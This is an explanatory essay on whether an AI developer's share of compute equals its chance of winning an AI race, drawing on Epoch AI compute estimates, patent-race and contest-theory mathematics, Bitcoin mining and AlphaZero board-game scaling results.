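# Does a Developer's Share of Compute Equal Its Chance of Winning an AI Race?

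## Compute shares, races and what counts as winning

The few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often called frontier developers, are racing to build better ones. The work takes very large numbers of specialised chips, whose computing power people in the industry call *compute*. Some developers have far more compute than others. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 28 percent of the compute of the five largest American developers at the end of 2025. Does OpenAI therefore have a 28 percent chance of winning the race among them?

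The *proportional rule* is the claim that a developer's *win rate*, its probability of winning the race, equals its *compute share*, c_i / Σc_j, where c_i is the compute of developer i and Σc_j is the total compute of everyone in the race. There is a simple argument for this rule. Suppose several people search independently for one hidden object, past effort brings nobody any closer to it, and whoever finds it first keeps the whole prize. In such a *first-to-find race*, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the combined search speed, because someone who searches twice as fast is twice as likely to find the object at any moment. If AI developers are in this kind of race and their search speed is proportional to their compute, the proportional rule holds. Each of these assumptions could fail for AI development, and some probably do.

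An economic model of an AI race needs a formula that turns effort or capability into a chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two countries racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), uses a logistic curve. The country ahead in capability is more likely to win, and a parameter for technological uncertainty sets how much more likely. As that uncertainty falls to zero, the leader's chance of winning rises to 100%, however small its lead.

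How much a government gains by restricting a rival's chips depends heavily on how shares of compute translate into chances of winning. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If those two countries were the only contestants and the proportional rule held, China would win about 12 percent of the time. Its chance might be close to zero under a rule that favours the larger side, and could be far above 12 percent under one that favours the smaller side.

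Developers justify very large spending by citing their need for compute. Anthropic has committed at least $542 billion to future compute and infrastructure, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It told prospective shareholders that building frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". The compute figure OpenAI gave investors rose from around $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. This spending also serves customers, in addition to improving a developer's chance in a race. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) lists compute, distribution and capital among the things the company needs to meet customer demand, and Anthropic took in $11.6 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 while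 spending $5.6 billion on compute.

### What developers use compute for

*Training compute* is used for the run that produces a finished model. *Research compute* is used to run smaller experiments, test ideas that may not work, generate artificial training data, and train models that the developer never releases. *Inference compute* is used to run finished models for users, such as when ChatGPT answers a question. Outsiders often group training and research compute together as R&D compute, partly because they do not know where a given company draws the line between the two.

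Only part of a developer's compute directly helps it in a race. While a chip is answering customers' questions, it is not helping to develop the next model, though it earns money that can buy more chips later. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models competing labs that divide their chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, only capability research moves a lab towards its goal. Gan's baseline, which is an illustration and not an estimate for any real company, puts 50 percent of compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers.

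Outsiders know more about how OpenAI splits its compute between R&D and inference than about any other developer's split. For 2024, Epoch AI put the cost of OpenAI's R&D compute at about $5 billion and its inference compute at $1.8 billion, so nearly three quarters went to R&D. These figures come from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and they include projections for the last quarter. OpenAI spread the cost of its research compute over "multiple years", which Epoch AI guessed meant two. In 2025, as OpenAI served more users, the split became roughly even.

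Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs that produced released models accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024, or 9.6 percent. Their estimate for GPT-4.5, for instance, multiplies a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 chips by a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they found shares of 22.6 and 12.3 percent. These shares of spending probably understate the final runs' share of the calculations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments. Even so, most R&D compute at all three companies went into finding out what works. This makes the comparison with a search more apt than it would be if developers used all their chips for one enormous run, and it makes the size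 of a developer's largest training run a poor guide to the effort behind it.

### How much compute the largest developers use

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the method compares a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations with that of an H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Peak speed is an imperfect measure. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI's Jason Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much over that year as its 8-bit compute did.

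The December 2025 estimates cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now owned by SpaceX). They combine compute used for research, training and inference. The last column shows each developer's median estimate divided by the sum of the five medians.

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
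| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

Developers rarely disclose which chips they use, so Epoch AI relied on indirect evidence that varied widely in quality. For each developer, it gave every uncertain input a range, drew many random values from those ranges, and reported the median result and the range containing 90 percent of results. The inputs are in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

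OpenAI's figure has a good starting point, because the company disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted power into chips using the mix of models that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is reassuringly close. SpaceXAI's figure is also fairly firm, since most of its chips sit in two large sites near Memphis that SpaceX has described in some detail. (The documentation gives a slightly higher median than the September announcement, 635,000, with an interval of 587,000 to 787,000.)

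The figure for Anthropic relies on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI is a competitor, so the source isn't neutral. The estimate implies that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but its reported cloud bill in 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap. A total above one million H100-equivalents is plausible, because one Indiana campus that Amazon reportedly built for Anthropic held about 470,000, and Anthropic rents many more chips elsewhere.

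The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are weakest on how each parent company divides its chips. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that 69 percent of them were running and assigned 46 percent of those to DeepMind, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent. A similar calculation gives Meta's lab about half of Meta's running chips, with a range that Epoch AI itself calls "vibe-sy".

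Google also shows why compute should be measured by the chips a developer uses, not the chips it owns. A ranking by ownership would put Google far ahead, with nearly three times the compute that OpenAI used. But Google rents a large share of its chips to other companies, including Anthropic, and needs some of the rest for products such as advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so they would hardly appear in the ranking.

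The intervals are wide enough to make the 28 percent figure uncertain. If OpenAI were at the bottom of its interval, DeepMind at the top of its own, and the other three at their medians, OpenAI's share would be 19 percent and DeepMind's 39 percent. If OpenAI were at the top and DeepMind at the bottom, their shares would be 36 and 17 percent. Both cases are unlikely, but Epoch AI itself claims only that OpenAI "may have had a narrow lead".

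Shares of R&D compute matter more for a race, but they are even less certain. OpenAI used about 900,000 of its H100-equivalents for R&D. Epoch AI thinks it quite plausible that DeepMind used more, which would reverse the order of the top two. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 compute budget on research and training. If "most" meant 60 percent of its chips, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would have had about 80 percent as much R&D compute as OpenAI, although its total compute was only 68 percent as large.

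A developer's share also depends on which competitors are counted. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the five developers in the table together used less than half of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 percent of the world total. The world total is the wrong denominator, because much of the remaining compute does work unrelated to frontier models. The five developers' total is probably wrong too, because it leaves out Chinese developers, who compete with far fewer chips. Each developer added to the total lowers the others' shares. Epoch AI also cautions that the developers with the most compute are "not necessarily the leaders in model quality".

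Developers' shares of compute can also change quickly. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling, and he puts Anthropic's bill for July to September 2026 alone at close to $10 billion. Some of Anthropic's spending pays for chips that were previously part of a competitor's effort. In May 2026 it agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first Memphis data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents.

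### What counts as winning

"Winning an AI race" may mean reaching some capability first, having the best model on a given date, or gaining the largest commercial or strategic advantage. A developer can do one of these without the others, and its compute share may predict one well and another poorly.

Of the possible meanings of "winning", reaching a capability first is the closest to finding the hidden object in a search. In Gan's model, the capability is an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, and each lab reaches it on a particular date. The target stays fixed, and labs get closer to it by using R&D compute.

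Winning can also mean having the best model at a given date, which requires no target. In the game at the centre of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies choose in each round between a safe step, worth 1.0 units of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds, after which each round has a 20 percent chance of being the last, and the company with more accumulated progress at the end wins. Suppose one company always takes the unsafe step and the other always takes the safe one. The faster company supplies 60 percent of the combined speed, so the proportional rule would give it a 60 percent chance of winning, but it always wins because each step adds a fixed amount of progress.

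In Gan's model, arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership but does not guarantee it. The size of the prize can also vary. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and lies between 0 and 1. When W is near zero, the two payoffs are almost the same. Inference compute does little to bring a capability closer, but it matters a good deal for a commercial prize because a developer that cannot serve its customers will not keep them.

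### Four views of the proportional rule

Answers to the opening question fall roughly into four camps.

- Compute share is a fair estimate of a developer's chance, because nobody knows where the next advance lies and more compute buys proportionally more attempts at finding it.
- The largest developer wins more often than its share, because progress builds up over time and a lasting advantage in speed leaves little room for luck.
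- The largest developer wins less often than its share, because each extra chip adds less to the speed of research than the one before and rivals can use much of what the leader discovers.
- There is no single fixed prize, so a compute share cannot be anyone's chance of winning it.

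## Why independent searchers win in proportion to their speed

The four camps disagree about AI development, but they can all accept the mathematics behind the proportional rule. Two short, quite different derivations give the same formula. The example throughout has two developers, one with twice the compute of the other, and assumes for now that doubling compute doubles search speed.

### Searching with a constant chance of success

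Suppose both developers are looking for the same discovery through *memoryless search*, in which past effort does not change the chance of succeeding next. A searcher's *hazard rate* (λ) is its chance per unit of time of succeeding now, given that it has not succeeded yet. In memoryless search, this rate is constant. Let it be 2 a year for the larger developer and 1 a year for the smaller one. Over a short period, the chance of success is about the rate multiplied by the length of the period, so a rate of 2 a year means a chance of about 2/365 on any one day, not a 200 percent chance over a year.

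On any given day, the larger developer has about a 2/365 chance of making the discovery, and the smaller one has about a 1/365 chance. (The chance that both succeed on the same day is about 1 in 67,000, and it approaches zero if we use shorter and shorter periods instead of days.) So if the discovery comes on that day, the probability that the larger developer made it is 2/3. This is true of every day, so the larger developer's chance of winning the race is also 2/3.

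An exact derivation also shows how long the race lasts. If we divide t years into n equal steps, a searcher with hazard rate λ fails in one step with a probability close to 1 − λt/n, and in all of them with a probability close to (1 − λt/n)^n. As the steps get shorter, the second probability approaches e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Statisticians call this kind of waiting time *exponential*, and its average is 1/λ. Working alone, the larger developer would need six months on average and the smaller one a year.

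If the two search independently, the chance that both are still searching after t years is e^(−2t) × e^(−t) = e^(−3t). So the wait for the first discovery is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of the two hazard rates, 3 per year. The wait averages four months.

For searcher i to win in a short interval dt after time t, everyone must have failed up to t and i must then succeed. With Σλ_j for the sum of all the hazard rates, the probability of this is e^(−Σλ_j t) × λ_i dt. Adding up over all possible times gives

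∫ λ_i e^(−Σλ_j t) dt = λ_i / Σλ_j,

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The larger developer wins with probability 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and the smaller one with probability 1/3. If every developer's hazard rate is the same constant times its compute, the constant cancels and leaves c_i / Σc_j, which is the proportional rule.

That constant measures how easy the target is to find. Nobody knows its value for a capability that does not exist yet, but it doesn't affect the win rates. If the target were ten times harder to find, the hazard rates would be 0.2 and 0.1 a year and the first discovery would take 40 months on average, but the win rates would still be 2/3 and 1/3. The win rates do depend on the number of rivals. At the original hazard rates, adding a third developer with a rate of 1 a year would lower the larger developer's chance to 1/2 and leave the other two with 1/4 each.

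### Who wins does not depend on when

Real races may have a deadline, after which a discovery is worth nothing. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, an early economic model of firms racing for a patent, derived the chance that firm i has won by time t:

(λ_i / Σλ_j) × (1 − e^(−Σλ_j t)).

The first factor is the firm's share of the combined hazard rate, and the second is the chance that anyone has succeeded by then. Multiplying them gives the following chances for the two developers.

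| Deadline | Larger developer wins | Smaller developer wins | Nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 7% | 78% |
| 6 months | 52% | 26% | 22% |
| 1 year | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| None | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The larger developer is twice as likely to win, whatever the deadline. The length of a race gives no information about who won it. An outsider could therefore be badly wrong about when an AI capability will arrive and still be right about each developer's chance of reaching it first.

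Although the smaller developer searches more slowly, its wins come after four months on average, the same as the larger developer's. This is because the larger developer usually finishes first in races where the smaller one would have needed a long time.

### The highest of many random draws

In the second route, each developer draws one random number per unit of compute, all from the same distribution, and the highest number wins. This requires no clock or target. In the example, the larger developer draws two numbers and the smaller draws one. Nothing distinguishes the three numbers in advance, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the larger developer wins with probability 2/3. In general, a developer with n_i draws wins with probability n_i / Σn_j.

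This is true whatever the distribution, as long as ties are impossible. The numbers could cluster around an average, as people's heights do, or the largest could be many times bigger than the rest, as with people's wealth. The distribution affects how far ahead the winner is, but not how often each developer wins.

Fullerton and McAfee (1996), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, used this model for research tournaments, in which a sponsor pays a prize for the best innovation. (The *Journal of Political Economy* published the paper in 1999.) Let F(x) be the chance that a single draw falls below x. All of a firm's z_i draws then fall below x with probability F(x)^z_i. The firm wins if its best draw is x and all its rivals' draws are lower. Adding up over every x, with u standing for F(x), gives

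∫ z_i u^(Σz_j − 1) du = z_i / Σz_j,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The distribution F has dropped out, as the symmetry argument says it must. Fullerton and McAfee wanted to know how many firms a sponsor should admit. They found that, under a condition on the firms' costs, admitting only two is the cheapest way to obtain a given amount of research.

Economists had already treated research as the best of several draws. *Microeconomic Foundations of Research and Development* (Lee, 1978) describes a 1976 model by Evenson and Kislev in which a single decision maker pays for a number of draws and adopts the best technology among them if it beats the current one. The model has no race, but in it too, most attempts lead nowhere and only the best one counts.

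With random draws, the proportional rule also holds when winning means having the best model on a given date. Random draws do not accumulate as the fixed steps did in the two-company game described earlier. If a model's quality depends mostly on the best idea found in many independent experiments, the smaller developer will have the better model in about a third of cases.

A minimum standard changes the formula in the same way as a deadline. Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang (2024) show in *Tournaments with a Standard* that a contestant's chance of winning is its share of the draws times the chance that at least one draw by any contestant meets the standard. If one developer has 20 draws, the other has 10, and each draw has a 10 percent chance of meeting the standard, the larger developer wins 64 percent of contests, the smaller one wins 32 percent, and nobody wins the other 4 percent.

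### When search speeds change

The result also holds when hazard rates change over time. Suppose the smaller developer's hazard rate at time t is g(t), which can rise and fall freely, and the larger developer's is always 2g(t). If the discovery comes at time t, the probability that the larger developer made it is 2g(t)/(g(t) + 2g(t)) = 2/3. So the larger developer's chance of winning stays at 2/3 even if both speed up enormously as they install new chips, provided they speed up by the same factor and one of them eventually succeeds.

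We can treat each unit of compute as a separate searcher. If three identical units search independently, each is equally likely to finish first, by the same symmetry as with the draws. The argument still holds if each unit learns from its own failures, but it fails if a developer pools what its units learn.

To see the difference, suppose one of a very large number of boxes contains the prize, and each developer opens them in its own random order, never opening the same box twice. The larger developer would get through all the boxes in six months and the smaller one in a year. The larger developer then wins 75 percent of the time, rather than 67 percent. After three months, it has half the boxes left while its rival has three quarters, so the ratio of their hazard rates has risen from 2:1 to 3:1.

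When the ratio of hazard rates changes during a race, a developer's chance of winning is its average share of the combined hazard rate at the moment of discovery. Suppose the smaller developer doubles its speed after four months and draws level. There is a 63 percent chance that the race is over by then, so the larger developer wins 0.63 × 2/3 + 0.37 × 1/2, or about 61 percent of the time. A developer's share of compute at the start of a race can therefore overstate its chance of winning if a competitor is growing faster, as Anthropic was relative to OpenAI in Epoch AI's spending estimates.

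### How economists arrived at the formula

The patent-race literature was mainly about how much firms spend on research and whether that is more than is best for society. In Loury's model, identical firms each pay a lump sum at the start, and a firm that pays x_i gets a hazard rate of h(x_i). A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total hazard rate, which need not equal its share of spending, because h may at first rise faster than spending and beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, studied how competition affects the speed of research and the risks firms take, and found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society.

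Lee and Wilde (1980), in their own *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one part of Loury's model so that firms also pay for research as they go, and stop paying when someone succeeds. With this change, each firm spends more on research when it has more rivals, which reverses one of Loury's main conclusions.

Predictions about spending are thus sensitive to details that are hard to check. The formula for who wins is the same in both models, because it depends only on the hazard rates and not on why firms chose them. This makes the formula easier to apply to AI developers, because outsiders can estimate their compute directly and don't need to know why OpenAI, for example, rents as many chips as it does.

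The economist Jennifer Reinganum objected that firms in these models choose their investment only once. She argued that a reasonable model must let them adjust their spending during the race. If they do, the ratio of their hazard rates may change, and the initial shares no longer determine the win rates.

Gordon Tullock reached the same formula by studying the lobbying that firms do to win favours such as a monopoly. His 1980 model includes no search. Effort works like buying lottery tickets, so a contestant who exerts effort e_i wins with probability e_i / Σe_j. Economists call a formula that turns efforts into chances of winning a *contest success function*, and Drugov and colleagues describe Tullock's contest as arguably the most popular winner-take-all model. The model is usually used to predict how much contestants will spend. For example, two identical contestants who both know the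 rules will each spend a quarter of the prize's value.

In 1996, Stergios Skaperdas derived a formula of this kind from general principles. He required that more effort help the contestant who makes it and hurt the others, that the contestants' names make no difference, and that removing one contestant leave the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Any rule that meets these requirements gives contestant i a chance of f(x_i) / Σf(x_j), where x_i is that contestant's effort and f is an increasing function. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same factor must also leave the chances unchanged, f must be a power function, which gives x_i^r / Σx_j^r.

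The power r is the *decisiveness exponent*. If one developer has twice the other's compute, it wins 67 percent of the time when r = 1, 80 percent when r = 2 and 59 percent when r = 1/2. All three values satisfy Skaperdas's principles, so the justification for the proportional rule, r = 1, has to come from how the search works and not from those principles.

We can interpret r as a measure of how little luck matters. Drugov and colleagues note that Tullock's formula also results if a contestant's performance is the logarithm of its effort plus a random amount from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. The standard form of this distribution gives r = 1. Halving the random amounts gives r = 2, because luck then overturns the larger contestant's advantage less often. So the proportional rule corresponds to one particular amount of luck, and AI development may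 have more or less.

### When a patent race and Tullock's contest are the same game

Two contests can give the same chances of winning and still lead people to spend different amounts, so they are the same game only if their payoffs match too. Hinnosaar (2018), in *Optimal sequential contests*, credits Baye and Hoppe (2003), in *The strategic equivalence of rent-seeking, innovation, and patent-race games*, with the first proof that patent races and Tullock contests can be equivalent. Hinnosaar's version requires hazard rates to be proportional to spending and firms to be very patient.

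Patience matters because a patent race takes time, and money in the future is worth less than money now. If the prize is v and firms discount the future at a rate of δ a year, the prize is worth

v × λ_i / (Σλ_j + δ)

to firm i at the start, before it subtracts its costs. As δ falls towards zero, this approaches v × λ_i / Σλ_j, which is Tullock's payoff before costs. Hinnosaar's text has the discount rate going to infinity for patient firms, but this must be a misprint. At an infinite discount rate the prize would be worth nothing to anyone, and the formula above, which follows from Hinnosaar's own integral, would fall to zero. Lee and Wilde's model has the same expression for a firm's expected benefit, which confirms that the limit should be zero. (In Loury's version the prize is a yearly income that lasts forever, so its total value grows without limit as δ falls. One has to hold that total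 value fixed when taking the limit.)

With a prize of 1 and a discount rate of 5 percent, the race is worth 0.656 to the larger developer and 0.328 to the smaller one, compared with 0.667 and 0.333 in Tullock's contest. The difference is small because the race takes only four months on average. If hazard rates were a hundred times lower, the average wait would be 33 years and the values would fall to 0.25 and 0.125. Discounting changes how much developers should be willing to spend, because extra speed also brings the prize forward. But it doesn't change their chances of winning at given speeds, so the proportional rule holds at any discount rate.

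### The assumptions behind the proportional rule

Bitcoin mining comes close to satisfying all of the following assumptions by design. For AI development, each one is open to question.

1. Search speed is proportional to compute. If twice the compute made the larger developer only 1.5 times as fast, it would win 60 percent of the time. Loury's function h allows for exactly this kind of diminishing return.

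2. Progress does not accumulate within a developer. Keeping a record of opened boxes was enough to raise the larger developer's win rate to 75 percent. In a race with many stages, small advantages can also add up, as Hammond (2022), in *On the Trail of Lost Pennies*, notes of games in which players compete for one move after another.

3. The developers search independently, so that one's luck is unrelated to the other's. If both tried the same ideas in the same order, the faster one would reach the right idea first every time. Its win rate would be 100 percent, however small its advantage in speed.

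4. There are no spillovers, meaning progress that one developer makes and its rivals can use. This differs from independence, because developers can start with unrelated ideas and still learn from each other's results. Even a patented breakthrough can help competitors, as Lee points out, because it tells them that the area of research is workable.

5. Everyone starts at the same time and from the same point. If the smaller developer began three months early, it would win 48 percent of the time instead of 33. A head start in quality can matter even more. In Fullerton and McAfee's model, a firm that already holds the best innovation wins if nobody draws a better one. Suppose the smaller developer, with one draw against two, starts with something better than 90 percent of draws. It then wins 82 percent of the time.

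6. There is one prize of fixed size, and the first to succeed gets all of it. Lee called the "fixed reward" and "winner gets all" assumptions of the patent-race models clearly unrealistic. The profit from an innovation, he argued, depends on demand for the final product and on how much of it the firm already makes.

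## The case that compute share is a fair estimate

The proportional rule holds almost exactly in Bitcoin mining, where designers built the contest to satisfy its assumptions. Some games between trained AI systems have also come close to following it, though nobody designed them to. Supporters can also argue that some of the largest unknowns in AI development make little difference to who wins.

### Bitcoin mining

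Bitcoin is a digital currency that records transactions in a public chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to add each new block. A fixed formula turns any input into a number called a *hash*, and to add a block, a miner has to find an input whose hash is below a set value. No one knows how to predict a hash without computing it, so miners try one input after another, and each attempt has the same tiny chance of success. Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, therefore treat each miner's wait for a block as exponentially distributed, with a rate proportional to its computing power. Under this model, a miner with twice the power of its only rival finds 2/3 of the blocks on average.

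The network regularly adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that a block appears every ten minutes on average. If every miner doubled its computing power, the puzzle would become twice as hard and nobody's share would change. A home miner might wait years for a block, so most miners join pools that split their rewards. Joining a pool makes a miner's income steadier without changing its average, because a pool finds blocks in proportion to its members' combined power.

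Cryptographers call a puzzle like this one *progress-free* because solving it requires a memoryless search. Designers want this property because it gives small miners a reason to take part. If each puzzle instead took a fixed amount of calculation, the fastest miner would solve every one first. The others would earn nothing, and a single miner would soon control a currency that was meant to have no owner.

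Hashing has no use outside the currency, so some people have proposed that miners train machine-learning models instead. But training is not progress-free, since each step improves on the model from the previous step. Suppose two miners race to train a model to a set accuracy. One has twice the computing power and typically finishes in half the time, and luck makes any run up to 20 percent longer or shorter. The larger miner then takes 40 to 60 percent of the smaller one's typical time, while the smaller one takes at least 80 percent of it, so the larger miner wins every race.

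The same would be true of two AI developers racing to finish a training run of known length. Anyone defending the proportional rule for AI has to argue that the rest of a developer's research is more like hashing. That research does use most of the compute. Denain and Wu estimate that it accounted for about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Even in Bitcoin, a miner can get more than its share by hiding the blocks it finds. Miners accept the longest chain as valid, and blocks on shorter branches earn nothing. In what Eyal and Sirer call selfish mining, a pool of miners that finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one, while everyone else keeps looking for a block the pool already has. If the pool gets two or more blocks ahead, it can wait until the others have almost caught up and then publish its longer branch, so their recent blocks earn nothing. Both sides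 waste some work, but the honest miners waste a larger proportion of theirs.

The pool takes a risk when it is only one block ahead, because another miner may find a block and draw level. The result depends on γ, the fraction of the other miners that build on the pool's block. Selfish mining pays if the pool has more than (1 − γ)/(3 − 2γ) of the total power. That threshold is a third when γ is 0, a quarter when γ is 1/2, and zero when γ is 1. Eyal and Sirer argued that a pool could bring γ close to 1 in the Bitcoin of 2013 by adding many fake miners to the network to spread its blocks quickly. By their formula, a pool with a third of the power gets 38 percent of the blocks when γ is 1/2 and 44 percent when γ is 1.

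A miner with two thirds of the power can do even better by ignoring its rival's blocks. Its own chain will eventually be longer, so it will collect every reward. The search for each block is still memoryless in all these cases, but each block builds on earlier ones and only the longest chain earns rewards. AI developers can also keep a discovery secret while their rivals use compute to look for it. So even if the search for each idea were memoryless, the larger developer's share of success over a long series of ideas might not be 2/3.

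### Games between trained models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The models learned with AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network improves by playing against itself. Jones varied the size of the network, the length of training and the size of the board, from 3×3 to 9×9. Models saved at various points in training then played 1,024 games against each opponent, half with each colour.

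Jones converted the results into Elo ratings, which are best known from chess. A player rated d points above an opponent should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Among the best models at each level of compute, ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. In Jones's summary, a model needed about twice its opponent's compute to win 2/3 of the time.

The summary rounds the result towards the proportional rule. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so if tenfold compute added exactly 400 points, the odds of winning would equal the compute ratio and the rule would hold. The decisiveness exponent r is the number of points gained per tenfold compute, divided by 400. Jones's 500 points give r = 1.25, so twice the compute gives odds of 2^1.25, or about 2.4 to 1, and a win rate of 70 percent. A model would need only 1.74 times its opponent's compute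 to win 2/3 of the games.

Jones noticed that the result resembled the contest in which each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. Perhaps each model has a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the model with the better strategy wins. With evidence from one game, Jones could only call the resemblance "serendipity", but hoped to see whether other games showed the same pattern.

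Two other games did not follow the proportional rule. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero models on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces on a board with rotating quarters. They found an exponent of 0.55 in both games, although Pentago has far more possible moves per turn. The table compares these results with the proportional rule.

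| Contest | Points per tenfold compute | Exponent r | Win rate with 2× compute | Win rate with 10× compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional rule | 400 | 1 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex (Jones) | 500 | 1.25 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago (Neumann and Gros) | 220 | 0.55 | 59% | 78% |

Neumann and Gros could not explain why their exponent was less than half of Jones's. The gap might come from the games or from the networks, since Jones made larger networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros only made them wider. They also warned that tuning the training settings could change their exponents, and thought the existence of a power law mattered more than the exact exponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) later added Oware and checkers. In both games, playing strength followed a power law in network size over at least part of the range, but this does not give an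 exponent for compute.

If one developer has twice the compute of another, the proportional rule gives it a 67 percent chance of winning, which lies between the measured win rates of 59 and 70 percent. This is decent support for using the rule as a rough guide to such games. The rule applies only while extra compute still helps, because two models that both play perfectly will split their games evenly whatever their compute.

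A race to build a model differs from a game between models. If the two developers each trained a Hex model, the larger developer's model would be about 150 Elo points stronger and would lose about 30 percent of its games against the other. But if winning the race means having the stronger model, the larger developer would win almost every time, unless luck in training outweighed the difference in compute.

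Much of the chance in these games comes from how researchers run them. Neumann and Gros had their models choose moves partly at random, because otherwise every game between the same two models would have been identical. More randomness would have narrowed the gaps in ratings and lowered the exponent. So r in these experiments depends partly on a setting the researchers chose, and there is no reason to expect AI development to involve the same amount of luck.

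Every model in Jones's main results searched equally hard before each move, but a model with less training could make up for it by searching harder. Ten times the training compute had about the same effect as 15 times the compute during play, so a model could offset an opponent's twofold advantage in training compute by using about 2.3 times as much compute per move.

Finally, the compute in these experiments went into applying AlphaZero, a method already known to work, whereas frontier developers use much of theirs to look for better methods. Jones's entire training effort took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

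### When nobody knows how hard the target is

Nobody knows in advance how hard a new capability will be to reach. That difficulty had no effect on the win rates in the memoryless race, and the same is true of any search in which everyone faces the same difficulty. We can write developer i's discovery time as

T_i = D × X_i / s_i,

where s_i is its search speed, X_i is its own luck, and D is the difficulty of the target. Whoever has the lowest X_i / s_i finishes first, whatever the value of D.

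Suppose the target is equally likely to be easy, with the original hazard rates of 2 and 1 a year, or hard, with rates a tenth as high. The larger developer has a 2/3 chance of winning in either case, so its chance is still 2/3 if we don't know which case is true.

An outsider's forecast of the date would change a good deal as the race went on. If a year passed without a discovery, the probability that the target was hard would rise from 50 to 94 percent. The expected rate of discovery by either developer would fall from 1.65 to 0.47 a year. Looking only at the dates, the outsider might conclude that the search is not memoryless, since the chance of success falls with time. The developers' discovery times would also be correlated, because a long wait for one would suggest a long wait for the other. The larger developer's chance of winning would still be 2/3 throughout. (It would change if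 both developers tried the same ideas in the same order, because they would then share their luck too.)

The argument from shared difficulty shows that a harder search leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged, whether or not that chance is proportional to compute. In the earlier example with boxes, the larger developer wins 75 percent of the time whether there are a thousand boxes or a million. The argument also requires difficulty to slow everyone by the same factor. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the target requires an experiment too big for the smaller developer to run. If the larger developer is certain to win in that case and has a two-thirds chance otherwise, its overall chance is about 83 percent.

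Differences unrelated to compute, such as the skill of a developer's researchers, are a bigger problem for the estimate than difficulty that all developers face, but they may not matter much if nobody knows whom they favour. Suppose each developer is, independently and with equal probability, either twice or half as productive as its compute suggests. One developer could then have four times the other's productivity per chip. Across the four possible combinations, the larger developer still wins an average of 64 percent of the time.

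Not knowing how much luck there is in AI development has a similarly small effect on the estimate. If r is equally likely to be 1/2, 1 or 2, the larger developer's chance is the average of 59, 67 and 80 percent, or about 68 percent. This may be the best argument for using compute share as an estimate. Someone who suspects that the rule is wrong but doesn't know in which direction should still give an answer close to the compute share. The argument loses its force once there is good evidence that r is well above or below 1.

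### Economic models of the race to AGI

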